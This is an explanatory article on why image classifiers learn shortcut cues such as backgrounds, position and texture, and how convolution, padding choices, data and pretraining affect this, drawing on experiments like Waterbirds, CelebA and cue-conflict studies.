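# How convolutional architectures, large datasets, data augmentation and transfer learning reduce shortcut learning in image models

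## What a shortcut cue is and why a model learns it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to rely on features that correlate with the right answer in their training data but have nothing to do with the task. An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cow" or "collapsed lung", to an image. It learns from labelled examples, but the labels don't mark which part of the image they refer to. If nearly all the cows in the examples stand on grass, a classifier that detects grass will get nearly all the cows right. If most patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, the classifier can identify most of these patients by detecting the tube.

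In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues collected failures of this kind from across the field and argued that they are symptoms of one problem. Networks that recognised cows on pasture failed to recognise them at the beach. One network labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

Grass is a shortcut cue here because it predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. The cow's shape is an intended feature, which people want the model to use because it still predicts the label when circumstances change. Shortcut cues can be less obvious than grass. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train image models, graffiti is correlated with freight cars, according to *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026). *Invisible Shortcuts* studies cues that people can barely see, mainly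 the traces that JPEG compression leaves in an image.

### Why the ordinary test misses a shortcut

A trained classifier is a decision rule that assigns a label to every possible image. Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every rule, including useless ones like "call it a cow if any pixel is dark". A smaller set contains the rules that label the training images correctly. Some of these only memorise the training images and fail on new images of the same kind, which is overfitting. A still smaller set contains the rules that also label new images of the same kind correctly. This set includes the intended solution, which keeps working when the images change in ways that should not matter. A shortcut is a rule in this set that fails after such changes.

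Developers usually look for overfitting by shuffling their data, holding part of it back and testing the model on that part. This is an in-distribution test, a test on data drawn like the training data. It catches a model that has memorised its examples, because accuracy drops on the images held back. It does not catch a model that detects grass, because the cows in the held-back images stand on grass too, and a bigger held-back set from the same source would have the same flaw. Exposing the shortcut takes an out-of-distribution test, on data that differ from the training data systematically, such as photographs of cows on beaches. (A small network that told stars from moons by their position in the image passed the first kind of test and fell to guessing on the second.)

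If grass and cow shape both fit the labels, the training data cannot show which one the model is meant to use. The choice has to come from the way the model learns or from people who know what they want it to do.

### Cows, camels and the worst group

Average accuracy can be misleading. For example, a dataset might contain 500 photographs of cows, 95% of them on grass, and 500 of camels, 95% of them on sand. A rule that labels grass photographs "cow" and sand photographs "camel" is right 95% of the time, but it gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong. A rule based on the animal's shape might be right only 90% of the time, but with the same accuracy on any background.

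| Group | Images | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All images | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |

The background rule gets 950 images right and the shape rule 900, so a developer who goes by average accuracy will pick the background rule. If half of the animals stood on the other animal's background, the background rule would score 50% and the shape rule would still score 90%. The background rule's accuracy equals the share of animals on their usual background, so it beats the shape rule whenever that share is above 90%.

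Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the combination of label and cue where it does worst. Here it is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the shape rule, so the shape rule correctly ranks higher. Computing it requires knowing the cue in advance and recording it for every test image. The groups that matter are also often tiny. With 25 cows on sand, a single photograph changes the score by four percentage points.

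Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds with almost exactly this structure. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare groups have enough images to measure accuracy on them. The reported average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

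The same team also used CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity portraits. Here the label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the shortcut cue is gender. The two were already correlated in the photographs. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in the usual way on both datasets. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was much lower, at 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, the latter below the 50% expected from random guessing. Yet on the training images, the same networks were at least 99.9% accurate even on their worst group. They had fitted the rare examples without learning anything from them that carried over to new ones, so the same model can both overfit and learn a shortcut, even though the two are defined differently.

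Waterbirds has a single shortcut cue, but Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that real photographs often have several. Volleyball pictures in ImageNet, for example, tend to have both a typical background and a typical second object. Their dataset UrbanCars therefore has two cues. The label is a car's body type, and both the background and a co-occurring object correlate with it in training. According to the paper's supplement, the body types are equally common in the training set, which keeps class imbalance from affecting the results. In Waterbirds, by comparison, fewer than a quarter of the training images show waterbirds.

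### Why training favours the easier cue

The background rule in the cow example is more accurate than the intended one, which may be why a model learns it. Networks also pick up shortcut cues that are worse predictors than the intended feature, because of how they learn.

Training measures a model's errors with a loss function and uses gradient descent to adjust the network's weights, step by step, in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is the size and direction of each example's push on the weights. Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which for two classes equals log(1 + e^−m) for each example. The margin, m, is positive when the model's answer is right and grows with its confidence in the correct class. The strength of the push is 1/(1 + e^m). This is 0.5 at a margin of zero, where the model gives both classes equal probability, and about 0.007 at a margin of 5, roughly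 75 times weaker.

Suppose a network has learned to detect grass and sand. It now classifies the 950 ordinary photographs with large margins, so they barely change its weights, although each shows an animal whose shape it could have learned from. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) is named after this effect. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved clouds of points in a plane. When the clouds were slightly further apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal direction and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, the common regularisers and another optimiser did not change this. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two coupled features of unequal strength, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the final response to the weaker one.

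However, once the ordinary photographs contribute little gradient, most of what remains comes from the 50 photographs with the wrong background. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that in capable models this can be enough to overcome the tendency to rely on the easy cue.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyzed how these forces compete in a case simple enough for proof. Their inputs are lists of values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither value predicts it alone. A third value agrees with the label most of the time, and a network can use it directly. They proved that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent on random batches learns the third value first, and exponentially fast. Large margins on the examples where the cue works then hold back learning of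 the intended feature. Accuracy tends to 100% where cue and label agree and to 0% where they disagree, even with enough data to learn the intended feature if the cue were absent.

The proof assumes that counterexamples are very rare and that their share of the data shrinks as the inputs get longer. In simulations with a larger share, the weight on the cue grew, overshot and fell back. Some neurons then learned the intended feature, while others kept the cue. A model can therefore learn the intended feature without unlearning the shortcut, so a good score does not show that the shortcut is gone.

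Gradient descent tends to find simple functions before complicated ones, a pattern researchers call simplicity bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The paper treats learning as data compression, where the best rule is the one that needs the fewest bits in total. Each rule takes a fixed number of bits to describe, plus more bits per training image for the labels it predicts badly. A background rule takes fewer bits to describe than a shape rule but more bits per image. If the shape rule took 2,000 more bits to describe and saved half a bit per image (invented numbers), it would have the smaller total after 4,000 images. In a test on handwritten digits with colour and watermark cues, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with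 the predicted sizes. The test used cleanly separable features, which ordinary photographs seldom have.

Simplicity bias is not always harmful, and its strength depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares plain stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features at a more even pace, on images of digits with an added pixel as the shortcut cue. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but plain gradient descent could do better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature.

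A model can learn a shortcut cue even when the intended feature predicts the label perfectly. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input values each. One value, the intended feature, always gave the correct label. Another, the shortcut cue, agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger. The remaining 298 were random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below 40% on test data where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

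Their explanation also depends on margins. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy converges toward the solution that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. A large cue needs only a small weight, so the model uses it for 90% of the examples. It then tells the other 10% apart by their individual noise, which doesn't help on new data. This resembles what happened on CelebA, where hair colour is plainly visible, yet the network fitted the blond men in training and failed on new ones. Puli and colleagues also showed that loss functions which encourage equal margins reduce shortcut learning, which is good evidence that the loss is part of the cause.

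### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that people often mean when they call a feature "easy". Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. In the cow example, it is 95% for the background and 90% for shape. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

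The team generated data from two hidden features so that they could vary the shortcut cue's predictiveness and availability independently. The intended feature predicted the label 90% of the time, and the cue was no more accurate. They made the cue more available by amplifying it in the input. Because the features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would rely somewhat on the cue, so the team measured shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the cue beyond that classifier's.

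The main result from Hermann and colleagues is that availability can override predictivity. When a cue was amplified enough, networks relied on it more than on the intended feature, even though the cue was the worse predictor. A cue that was right 85% of the time produced this bias when amplified 64-fold, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed almost no bias, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units introduced it. Hermann and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a two-layer network with the common ReLU units is always biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features.

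The finding on linear models seems to conflict with the result of Puli and colleagues, whose linear model failed badly. This is probably because the inputs in the Hermann experiments contained only the two features, without the random noise that would let a linear model memorise the exceptions.

In images, a feature's availability can depend simply on its size. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, relied on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. On images from Waterbirds, where the bird was 99% predictive, the network still relied on the background far more than its predictivity warranted. Shrinking the background relative to the bird, removing patches of it or taking out its colour all improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background. A background is more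 available to the network than the animal in front of it, partly because it usually covers more pixels.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines a cue's strength and its agreement with the label in a toy condition. If the intended feature is always right, a linear model favors the shortcut cue when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the cue and the intended feature in the input, and α is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. The two sides represent how strongly training initially pushes each weight. At 95% agreement, the cue needs to be only a little more than 1.1 times as strong as the intended feature, but at 60% it needs to be more than five times as strong. Making the cue harder to extract or making it agree with the label less often can therefore reduce shortcut learning.

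### Where the four defences act

Which solution a model finds depends on its inductive bias, meaning everything about the learning method that makes it prefer one solution to another that fits the data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation. Convolutional architectures, large datasets, data augmentation and transfer learning are common in image modelling, and each changes at least one of these factors.

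- **Convolution** acts on the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, which makes it harder to use position as a cue.
- **Large and varied datasets** act on the training data. They help to the extent that they bring in cows on sand and camels on grass.
- **Data augmentation** acts on the training data as well. The developer trains on altered copies of the images, cropped or recoloured for instance, and keeps the labels.
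- **Transfer learning** acts on the point from which optimisation starts. The network first trains on a large source dataset (pretraining) and then continues on the smaller target dataset (fine-tuning). In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, pretraining makes the intended rule cheaper to learn, so that fewer target images are enough to reach it.

All four methods normally leave cross-entropy loss in place, so a model still tends to stop learning from an example once any feature explains it. Using some of them doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models, which are convolutional, from pretrained weights but without augmentation, and the models still misclassified most of the blond men.

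## How convolution limits the use of position

An object's position in the image can be a shortcut cue. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) point out in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (convolutional neural networks) that photographers tend to place their subject in the centre, sofas at the bottom and the sky at the top. If one class usually appears in one part of the frame, a classifier can get the label right from position alone. Convolution makes this harder but does not prevent it.

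### A convolutional layer, step by step

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer processes this grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three pixels high and three wide. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. The sum is large if the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a vertical edge. The layer then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats this until it has covered the whole image. The sums form a grid called a feature map, which shows where the pattern occurs and how strongly.

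A 3 × 3 filter for colour images has 27 weights, nine for each colour, as Birchfield (2026) explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes written with AI. A layer usually applies many filters, and each one produces its own feature map. The next layer takes these maps as input, so its filters respond to combinations of patterns.

For one filter, the calculation is:

y(r, c) = b + Σ w(i, j, k) · x(r + i, c + j, k)

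Here x(r, c, k) is the value of colour k at row r and column c, w stands for the weights, and b is a constant called the bias. The sum runs over i and j from −1 to 1 and over the three colours. The weights depend on i, j and k but not on r or c, so the layer uses the same 27 weights everywhere in the image, which is called weight sharing.

A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output values. To turn a 224 × 224 colour image into 64 feature maps of the same size, a convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters needs 64 × 27 = 1,728 weights, leaving out biases. A fully connected layer has 150,528 inputs and 3,211,264 outputs, so it needs about 480 billion. It also has to learn to detect the same edge separately at every position, and it can treat an edge on the left differently from an edge on the right.

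Weight sharing determines what happens when the image shifts. If everything in the image moves down by s rows, the new image is x′(r, c, k) = x(r − s, c, k). Putting this into the formula gives:

y′(r, c) = b + Σ w(i, j, k) · x(r − s + i, c + j, k) = y(r − s, c)

When the input image shifts down by s rows, the feature map also shifts down by s rows. This property is called equivariance. The feature map still records the object's position, because it shows where the filter responded.

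Pooling can remove information about position. A pooling layer replaces a group of neighbouring values with a single one, usually their maximum or average. Global average pooling averages an entire feature map into one number. Shifting the map moves the values but does not change their average, so the output stays the same, a property called invariance. If a network consists of convolutional layers, global average pooling and a final layer that turns the averages into class scores, it should give an object the same label anywhere in the image.

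Convolution alone makes a network equivariant to translation, not invariant. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) attributes the common belief that convolutional networks are invariant by construction to confusion between these two properties. The derivation above also assumes that there is always another pixel to read beyond the edge of the image and that the layer computes an output at every position. Most real networks violate both assumptions.

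### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues used their star and moon images to compare the two kinds of network. Each image showed one shape on a 200 × 200 canvas. In the 4,000 training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter and the moons in the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore tell the stars from the moons by at least three features: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

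The fully connected network had three layers of 1,024 units each. It reached 100% accuracy in training but only 51.0% on 2,000 test images in which both shapes could appear anywhere. A single unit in such a network can represent the location rule, with positive weights on the pixels in the two star quarters and negative weights on the rest. The convolutional network had three convolutional layers, followed by global average pooling and a final layer, and reached 100% on both sets.

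According to a footnote in the paper, a convolutional network "would be prevented from taking this shortcut by design". Elsewhere, the paper describes convolution only as making location harder to use. The perfect score doesn't prove that the convolutional network learned shape. The test randomised the location of the shapes but not their size, so a network that counted white pixels would also have passed, and averaging over a whole feature map is a good way to count them.

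Birchfield ran a similar test with plus signs and circles on 16 × 16 images. A fully connected network and a convolutional network with global max pooling both learned to classify shapes near the centre perfectly. When tested on shapes near the corners, the fully connected network got 73.3% right and the convolutional network got 100%. Position did not predict the label in training. The fully connected network did worse because what it had learned about a plus sign in one place did not carry over to another.

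### How the border reveals position

When a 3 × 3 filter is centred on a pixel at the edge of an image, part of the filter extends past the image. If layers skip these positions, the feature map shrinks with every layer. Most networks avoid this by surrounding the image with zeros, which is called zero padding.

The padding zeros make the border detectable. For example, the filter [1, 1, 1] adds each pixel to its two neighbours. If the input is a row of five pixels that all have the value 1, the output is 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, because each end pixel has a padding zero as one of its neighbours. Applying the filter again gives 5, 8, 9, 8, 5, and a third time gives 13, 22, 25, 22, 13. Without a border, every value would be 27 after the third step, so even the middle pixel is now affected. Each layer carries the effect of the border one pixel further in.

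*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) describes the same effect in networks that generate images, where the number and arrangement of zeros around a pixel distinguish corners and edges from the interior.

Kayhan and van Gemert showed that a network with a single convolutional layer can use location. They placed an identical image patch in either the top left or the bottom right corner and trained the network to tell the two cases apart. The network had one 5 × 5 filter with zero padding, followed by global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in the feature map. It classified the images perfectly, though it could only have guessed if convolution and pooling discarded location.

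In a row of five pixels, for example, the filter [0, 0, 1] replaces each pixel's value with that of its right-hand neighbour, which shifts the row one step to the left. A bright pixel at the right end stays in the row, so [0, 0, 0, 0, 1] becomes [0, 0, 0, 1, 0], but one at the left end drops out, so [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] becomes [0, 0, 0, 0, 0]. The maximum of the output therefore depends on where the bright pixel was, and is 1 for the right end and 0 for the left.

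### How far from the border position can be read

Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether this matters only near the edges. They shrank ImageNet photographs to 56 × 56 pixels, placed each one in the top left or bottom right of a black square, and added a black frame around the square. They then widened the frame until the networks could no longer distinguish the two positions.

The result depended on the receptive field, the area of the input that can influence a single value in the last feature map. BagNet-33, a network with a receptive field of 33 × 33 pixels, failed when the photograph was far from the border. ResNet-18 still succeeded with a frame 128 pixels wide. In the 224 × 224 images commonly used with ImageNet, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from the nearest edge, so a network like ResNet-18 can use position anywhere in the image.

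Training also extended the range over which the networks could detect position. With randomly chosen, frozen filters, they could do so only fairly close to the border. Filters that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs worked further from the border, although nobody had trained them to detect position. Networks trained on the position task itself had the longest range.

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether ordinary pretrained networks encode position. They froze the weights of two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and trained a small added layer to turn the feature maps into a picture that gets steadily brighter from left to right. This target picture was the same for every photograph, so the layer could succeed only if the feature maps contained information about horizontal position. They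 measured success by the rank correlation between the output and the target, where 1 means that both rank the pixels by brightness in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

The correlation was 0.742 for VGG-16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152, but only 0.012 when the additional layer worked directly on the photographs. Completely black or white images gave even higher correlations, so the position information could not have come from what the photographs showed. Deeper layers of VGG-16 contained more position information. The correlation rose from 0.101 for the first block of layers to 0.657 for the fifth, as expected if the influence of the border spreads inward from layer to layer.

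Removing the padding from VGG-16 reduced the correlation from 0.742 to 0.381, which suggests that padding is a main source of position information. The size of the drop is hard to interpret, though, because the network had learned its weights with padding, and removing it afterwards may have disturbed other features.

### Why global pooling does not remove position

Global average pooling removes information about where in a feature map the filter responded, but not about which maps had a response. Padding allows one filter to respond only to objects in the top left and another only to objects in the bottom right, and comparing their averages still shows where the object is.

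Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*. They placed small photographs in the cells of a grid on a black background and trained a ResNet-18 to name the cell, using only the averages from global pooling. It named the correct cell 100% of the time on grids of 9, 25 and 49 cells. When they shuffled the order of the averages before the final layer, accuracy fell to 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4%. Shuffling destroys the information about which average belongs to which filter, so the drop is good evidence that position was stored in the order of the averages. Accuracy at recognising the object in the photograph fell much less, from 82.6% to 73.6% on the smallest grid.

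### Which padding reduces the leak

That position can be read from a network does not mean that a classifier uses it. Kayhan and van Gemert therefore set up a task in which position was a shortcut cue. Each image showed a red and a green block on a black background, and the network had to say which of the two was on the left. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were near the top and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it. The network had four convolutional layers and global max pooling, and the team compared four ways of treating the border:

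- **No padding** skips every position where the filter would hang over the edge.
- **Zero padding** adds just enough zeros to keep the feature map the same size.
- **Circular padding** continues the image with pixels from the opposite side.
- **Full padding** adds enough zeros for every weight of the filter to pass over every pixel, which makes the feature map larger than the input.

The table shows accuracy on both test sets. The last column comes from *Position, Padding and Predictions* by Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021). They trained a five-layer network on small photographs, using different kinds of padding, and then measured how well an extra layer could recover horizontal position. They also tried replicate padding, which repeats the outermost pixels, and reflect padding, which mirrors the image at its edge.

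| Border treatment | Accuracy, usual positions | Accuracy, reversed positions | Correlation with horizontal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% | 0.204 |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% | 0.406 |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% | 0.296 |
| Full padding | 89.7% | 89.7% | – |
| Replicate padding | – | – | 0.218 |
| Reflect padding | – | – | 0.212 |

With ordinary zero padding, the network learned position instead of colour order. Its accuracy was 99.8% on the in-distribution test, but it got more than nine in ten images wrong when the positions were reversed. With full padding, accuracy was lower on the in-distribution test but stayed the same when the positions were reversed. Circular padding also prevented the shortcut but reduced accuracy more, probably because it brings in content from the other side of the image.

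The two teams' findings about leaving out padding seem to conflict, probably because the experiments measured different things. Leaving it out gave the worst result on the coloured blocks, yet position was hardest to recover from the network trained without it. Without padding, no zeros mark the border, so a value in the feature map contains little information about where it is. But a 3 × 3 filter then covers a corner pixel only once, compared with nine times for an interior pixel. Objects near an edge therefore have less effect on the feature map, and a network can learn to use the difference.

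They also differ on wider padding. In both papers by Islam's team that measure padding directly, an additional layer working on raw photographs recovered position better with two rows of zeros around the image (0.397) than with one (0.274). Two rows are full padding for a 3 × 3 filter. The black background in the coloured-block task may explain the difference. Black pixels are also zeros, so the padding continues the background with no visible border, whereas a photograph usually stops abruptly where the zeros begin. Full padding may therefore block the shortcut completely on a black background but only partly on photographs.

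Removing padding altogether can reduce accuracy. Islam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to recognise small photographs placed anywhere on a large white canvas. On a grid of 169 cells, the network was right 79.7% of the time with zero padding and only 24.9% without padding. Full padding avoids this kind of loss of border information, but it made a ResNet-50 15% slower to train in tests by Kayhan and van Gemert. It helped most when data were scarce, raising accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% with 50 training images per ImageNet class but making little difference with the full dataset.

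### What subsampling does to small shifts

The derivation of equivariance also depends on the layer computing an output at every position. Most networks skip some positions to save computation. A convolutional layer with a stride of 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time, and a typical pooling layer keeps one value from each 2 × 2 block. Both are forms of subsampling, which makes the output depend on how the object lines up with the grid of sampled positions.

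Suppose an object produces the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 in a feature map, and a pooling layer keeps the maximum of each pair. The result is 0, 1, 0, 0, with an average of 0.25. If the object moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The two ones now fall into different pairs, so the result is 0, 1, 1, 0 and the average doubles to 0.5. After another step to the right, the average returns to 0.25. Global average pooling cannot correct this, because the values it averages have already changed.

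*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a test on handwritten digits. Accuracy rose and fell as the digits moved, and the distance between peaks equalled the size of the pooling block. The paper also examines VGG-16, an older design that passes its feature maps to fully connected layers without averaging them first. These layers have separate weights for each position, which brings back the problem that convolution was meant to solve. Shifting photographs by up to 50 pixels lowered VGG-16's accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points. Adding global average pooling after each pooling stage reduced the drop to 5 points.

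Blurring the feature maps before subsampling also helps, since it spreads each response over neighbouring pixels and makes exact alignment less important. Kayhan and van Gemert compared this method, called BlurPool, with full padding. They made two copies of each test photograph, each shifted by a random amount of up to 64 pixels, and counted how often ResNet-18 gave the same answer for both. The standard network did so for 86.4% of the pairs, compared with 88.3% with BlurPool, 88.4% with full padding and 90.0% with both. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the border and subsampling appear to be largely separate problems.

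Training can also make a network less sensitive to shifts. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on two crops of each image and penalised differences between their pooled values. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the share of answers that were consistent across shifts rose from 70.1% to 85.6%. On ImageNet, the gain was less than one percentage point.

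Subsampling is probably less useful as a shortcut than padding. Alignment with the sampling grid repeats every few pixels, so it cannot alone distinguish the top of an image from the bottom. Subsampling mainly makes predictions unstable.

### Shared filters find local markers anywhere

Weight sharing makes position harder to use, but it makes small local cues easier to learn. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists the ability to detect features regardless of position among the main properties of convolutional layers. That ability extends to watermarks as much as to cows' heads. In Birchfield's experiment, the network learned plus signs near the centre and recognised them in the corners. If the plus sign had been a photographer's logo that appeared on one class of images, the network would have found it in the corners just as reliably.

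Sharing filters across positions also reduces the number of examples needed to learn a feature. Suppose 1,000 training images carry the same watermark, spread evenly over 100 positions that do not overlap. A fully connected network has only about ten examples to learn from at each position. A convolutional network can use all 1,000 to train a single filter, which will also detect the watermark at positions where it never appeared in training.

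Global max pooling then outputs the strongest response in the feature map, wherever it occurs. Global average pooling reduces a response that occurs in only one place. If only one value in a 7 × 7 final map is nonzero, the average is 1/49 of that value. The last layer can compensate with a larger weight.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a real example of such a marker in hospital X-rays. A pneumonia classifier did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the classifier could predict it fairly well without learning much about the disease. Moving the token around the image would not have prevented this, since a filter that detects it in one corner also detects it in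 the others. Similarly, a small filter can recognise grass by its texture wherever it appears behind a cow.

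## Texture and other local cues that convolution leaves available

A texture, such as grass, fur, brick or elephant skin, is a pattern that repeats across a surface and looks much the same in any small piece of it. Since a convolutional network detects local patterns wherever they occur, it could recognise many objects by their textures without using their outlines. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about how far networks do this, partly because common ways of measuring it give different results.

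### Classifying an image from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a network that can use only small image patches. BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace most of the 3 × 3 filters. This limits the receptive field of the last layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side, in images 224 pixels wide.

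The network turns each patch p into a list of 2,048 feature values, f(p), and multiplies them by a set of weights for each class, w(c). The score of class c for the whole image is the average over all N patches:

score(c) = (1/N) Σ w(c) · f(p)

This sum doesn't depend on where a patch lies or what surrounds it, so rearranging the patches wouldn't change the score. Five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle. An ordinary ResNet-50 ends with the same averaging step, but each value it averages can draw on most of the image, so the network can learn shape even though its architecture doesn't require it.

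With 33-pixel patches, BagNet had the right class among its five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches it reached 80.5%, as good as AlexNet, the network that brought convolution into wide use in 2012. Brendel and Bethge also checked which patches counted most for each class. For the tench, a large fish, they were often fingers in front of a greenish background, because people like to hold a tench up when they photograph it. BagNet recognised flamingos by their beaks. Fingers and beaks are small shapes, not textures, which matters for the later dispute.

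Some ordinary networks behave similarly. When the team scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves local patterns, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. When the team masked several parts of an image at once, the effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the effects of masking each part alone, provided the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart. Distant parts interacted more in deeper networks such as ResNet-152. The scrambling algorithm also works poorly for ResNets, so this evidence is strongest for VGG-16, an old design.

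### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared how networks and people classify images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. The best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. The team made these images with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another.

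The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified all of these images correctly. The researchers then combined the photographs and textures into 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, and excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture categories matched.

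Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The networks classified the same images, and the team translated their answers into the 16 categories. The score was:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

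The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture category. Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 labelled the cat with elephant-skin texture an Indian elephant. In a control experiment, ten other people were told to go by texture but still showed a substantial shape bias.

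Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-trained networks are biased towards texture, and suggested that this might be a shortcut. They attributed the bias to the data rather than the architecture, because the same ResNet-50 architecture reached a shape bias of 81% when trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings. On this account, convolution makes texture easy to use, and ImageNet does little to encourage a network to learn other cues.

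### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the experiment's design. Style transfer carries over colours and small shapes as well as texture. It also covers the background, which gives the texture class an advantage in a network that averages over positions. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. And a network that follows the more prominent of two conflicting cues doesn't necessarily depend on that cue in ordinary photographs.

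Their alternative is to remove one kind of information and see how much accuracy a network loses. They chose 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and altered them in four ways:

- **Global shape:** they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which makes the tiles about 37 pixels wide.
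- **Texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- **Colour:** they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test and chose from written class names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional design, and MobileNetV3 is a small one. The last four rows show vision transformers, which use a different architecture.

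| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
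| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
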